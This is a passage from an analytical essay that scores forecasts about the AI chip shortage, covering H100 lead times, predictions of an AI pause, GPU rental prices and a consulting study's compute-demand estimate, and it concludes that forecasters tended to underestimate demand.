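The shortage eased quickly for most buyers. According to the bank UBS, the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months by February 2024. By the spring it was 8–12 weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* suggested that TSMC had expanded packaging faster than planned, or that American export restrictions had freed chips meant for China. Some companies began reselling H100s they weren't using, and Amazon let customers book chips for short periods. Developers of large models, who needed tens of thousands of chips, still faced delays of several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end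 H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*.

### Did AI companies have to pause?

In the spring of 2023, eMarketer's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace* predicted that the shortage could temporarily slow the market, but by less than the six-month pause some in the industry wanted. Romero (2023) went further on August 11 in *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break*, writing that AI progress was already slowing and that the break could last until 2024, though he was confident companies would get past it.

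OpenAI and Google introduced important products in the rest of 2023, although Romero's argument implied that the leading companies would launch few. OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT in September, though Altman had told the developers in London to expect it in 2024. In November it released GPT-4 Turbo, which could handle 128,000 tokens at a time. In May, OpenAI had lacked the chips to offer even a quarter of that length widely. Google announced Gemini in December.

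The one real pause came soon after GPT-4 Turbo's release, when OpenAI stopped accepting new paying ChatGPT subscribers for about a month because it had run out of capacity. That fits eMarketer's milder forecast, although a forecast that something "could" slow the market is almost impossible to get wrong.

Romero has a better case on models than on products, because no competitor clearly matched GPT-4 until early 2024, about a year after its release. But GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, so a year without a big jump was not unusual.

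Pascal quotes Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, who objected that the shortage was limiting product launches and model training in ways outsiders couldn't see. D'Angelo was probably right. The launches of late 2023 rule out a general pause, but some products may still have arrived later than they would have if chips had been plentiful.

### Did AI "hit a wall" in 2024?

In October 2023, the research firm Forrester warned in *Predictions 2024* that limited chip supplies would "taper down AI expectations" and that "AI processing will hit a wall in 2024". It expected large buyers such as cloud companies to suffer most and modest business uses to be unaffected.

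The prediction was mostly wrong, because the supply of AI computing kept growing in 2024 and companies didn't scale back their plans. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about 2.5-fold that year, down from sixfold in 2023. Forrester deserves some credit for expecting a slowdown, but growth was still fast. A year after the prediction, Forrester's *Predictions 2025* said companies had "sky-high expectations from AI".

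Forrester was right about who would be affected. In early 2024 a consultant told CIO Dive, "For most of my clients, there's no GPU shortage." Forrester's advice was less useful. Its research director, Glenn O'Donnell, suggested on the firm's podcast that companies choose three AI projects instead of 20 or 30. Another Forrester report warned that business buyers might wait up to a year for hardware, according to Computer Weekly's *Forrester*. A company that followed O'Donnell's advice in early 2024 would have shelved most of its projects just as waiting times were falling sharply.

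### When would the shortage end?

Pascal made one of the more accurate forecasts. In August 2023 he expected buyers of hundreds or thousands of H100s to face shortages at least until the end of the year, and possibly for part of 2024.

Liu predicted in September 2023 that TSMC's new packaging plants would relieve the shortage within a year and a half, or by about March 2025. H100 buyers got relief sooner, but packaging stayed short for much longer. According to TechPowerUp, TSMC said in October 2024 that it was doubling packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still outpace supply. TSMC still described packaging as short in July 2026. It built the capacity Liu had promised, but he underestimated how much customers would order.

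Others made the same mistake in 2024. Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia's growth might cool within two or three quarters, once the company had worked through its backlog and had only new orders to fill. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since risen about fivefold, from $22 billion to $115.8 billion. In *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*, Klotz expected that if waits kept shrinking, even the largest buyers would soon get all the chips they needed. In August 2025, Altman still said of OpenAI, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", according to Fortune (2025).

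Some analysts predicted a glut instead. SemiAnalysis forecast in December 2023 that the GPU rental market would cool, and *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported that it had. By October 2024, the hourly rent of an H100 had dropped from $8 to $2. In *$2 H100s*, Cheah called this the end of a bubble and advised readers to rent H100s rather than buy them.

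That advice held up for more than a year, since an H100 still rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026. Then rents rose. In the spring, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s at short notice on Amazon's cloud, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By the autumn, even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, Asianet Newsable reported. The rental market went from shortage to surplus and back in about three years, so a forecast of either could be right for a year and then badly wrong.

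### Would generative AI need only a third of the supply?

In September 2024, when H100s were easy to rent, Azhar and colleagues published a forecast that generative AI would use about 34% of the world's data-centre AI computing in 2028. They wrote it for the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank.

They distinguished training, fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a particular use) and inference, but estimated demand only for inference. They reasoned that few companies train large models, and that fine-tuning usually costs less than a tenth as much as pre-training. The 34% therefore leaves out all chips developers use for training and experiments.

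For inference, they assumed that by 2028, 30% of large businesses and 20% of smaller ones and of government bodies would use generative AI substantially. Each employee there would write some requests and also have one agent working every day. At two operations per parameter per token, each agent would need:

2 million tokens × 3 trillion parameters × 2 = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

The employee's own requests would need only about a twentieth as much computing, so the forecast depends almost entirely on agents. Azhar and colleagues put total demand at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2028 and supply at about 4 × 10³⁰. With those rounded totals, demand is 50% of supply. They are consistent with 34% only if, before rounding, demand was close to 1.5 × 10³⁰ and supply was close to 4.5 × 10³⁰.

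Events have overtaken several of the inputs:

| Input | Azhar and colleagues' assumption | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per worker per day | 0.8 million in 2026, 2 million in 2028 | about 24 million at Meta |
| Parameters used per token by agents | 3 trillion in 2028 | 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Supply at the end of 2025 | about 31 million H100-equivalents | 15–20 million |
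| Growth in supply after 2025 | 60% a year | 160% in the year to mid-2026 |

(The 31 million assumes that the study counted 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

Azhar and colleagues were right that agents would become widely available in 2025, which they noted was earlier than many experts expected. But they greatly underestimated how much text agents would process. If agents accounted for nearly all of the 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 450 million workers would be using 900 trillion tokens a day in 2028. Exponential View, the newsletter Azhar founded, estimates that the world's traffic was already about 430 trillion tokens a day in the spring of 2026. At its recent growth rate, traffic has probably since passed the study's figure for 2028.

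Meta's staff are far heavier users than most workers, so the first row of the table overstates the error for an average worker. The error in model size was in the opposite direction and may be even larger, though closed models are probably bigger than the two in the table.

By the study's method, running all 430 trillion daily tokens through models of Kimi's size would take only about 2% of the AI chips that existed at the start of 2026. Chips were still scarce, so this share is a poor measure of scarcity, especially since it leaves out the chips used for research. If developers use half of all AI chips for training and experiments, as OpenAI did in 2025, inference that needs 34% of all chips takes up 68% of the rest.

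Nobody can score the 34% forecast until 2028. The study concluded more broadly that computing would probably remain affordable and widely available in the coming years, and that businesses should prepare for abundance. This was right for most renters of computing until early 2026 and wrong after that. Azhar and colleagues did better with a side prediction that if AI-generated video strained the supply of computing, providers would charge consumers more, and high prices would hold demand down. OpenAI went further and closed Sora, its video generator.

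### Supply errors and demand errors

Sorting the mistakes by type shows a pattern:

| Forecast | View of supply | View of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Romero, 2023 | too pessimistic | about right |
| Forrester, 2023 | too pessimistic | about right |
| Liu, 2023 | about right | too low |
| Klotz, 2024 | about right | too low |
| Cheah, 2024 | about right | too low from 2026 |
| Azhar and colleagues, 2024 | too high for 2025, with growth too slow afterwards | far too few tokens, much larger models |

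Suppliers expanded faster than people who predicted a slowdown had expected, but once customers could get more computing, they wanted more of it than people who predicted relief had expected.

Many forecasts outside the hardware market also underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 24, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

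Revenue also grew faster than some forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year looks too high, because the companies would have to roughly double their third-quarter revenue within months.

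At least one forecast overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. But *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did, so this shortfall is compatible with Todd's findings.

Todd's review helps explain the shortage, although beating a revenue forecast doesn't show how fast AI products would have grown with ample hardware. Someone who underestimates demand for AI will also underestimate sales and overestimate how plentiful chips will be. Azhar and colleagues were optimistic about both products and hardware, and the unexpectedly high demand proved them right about products but wrong about hardware.

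### Why one past shortage is weak evidence

The 2023 shortage is the only one in generative AI that has clearly ended. Romero and Forrester were both wrong about it, but because they forecast the same event, their two errors are little more evidence than one would be. Bold predictions that AI progress will stall also attract attention, so failed ones are easier to find than cautious predictions that came true.

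The earlier shortage was also much smaller. Pascal estimated that the main buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s in total, worth $15 billion, and he admitted to some double counting. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026 provided almost five times as much computing power as that many H100s. Nvidia's forecast in August implied more than $100 billion of unmet demand.

The 2023 packaging shortage was also easier to fix. TSMC could double its packaging capacity in a year, but production of memory and advanced wafers, which are short now, can't be doubled that quickly. In 2023, AI companies could still take much more of both from other industries.

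Demand may also be more stable this time. Cheah, quoted by Willison (2024), attributed the 2024 surplus partly to fewer start-ups building their own large models. Many of those start-ups had bought or reserved chips before they had customers. In 2026 much of the demand came from businesses already paying for agents, which are less likely to disappear all at once.

In early 2024, companies began reselling chips they didn't need, which was one of the first signs that the shortage was easing. AI start-ups were doing the same with rented servers in December 2026, so this comparison, unlike some others, doesn't suggest a longer shortage.
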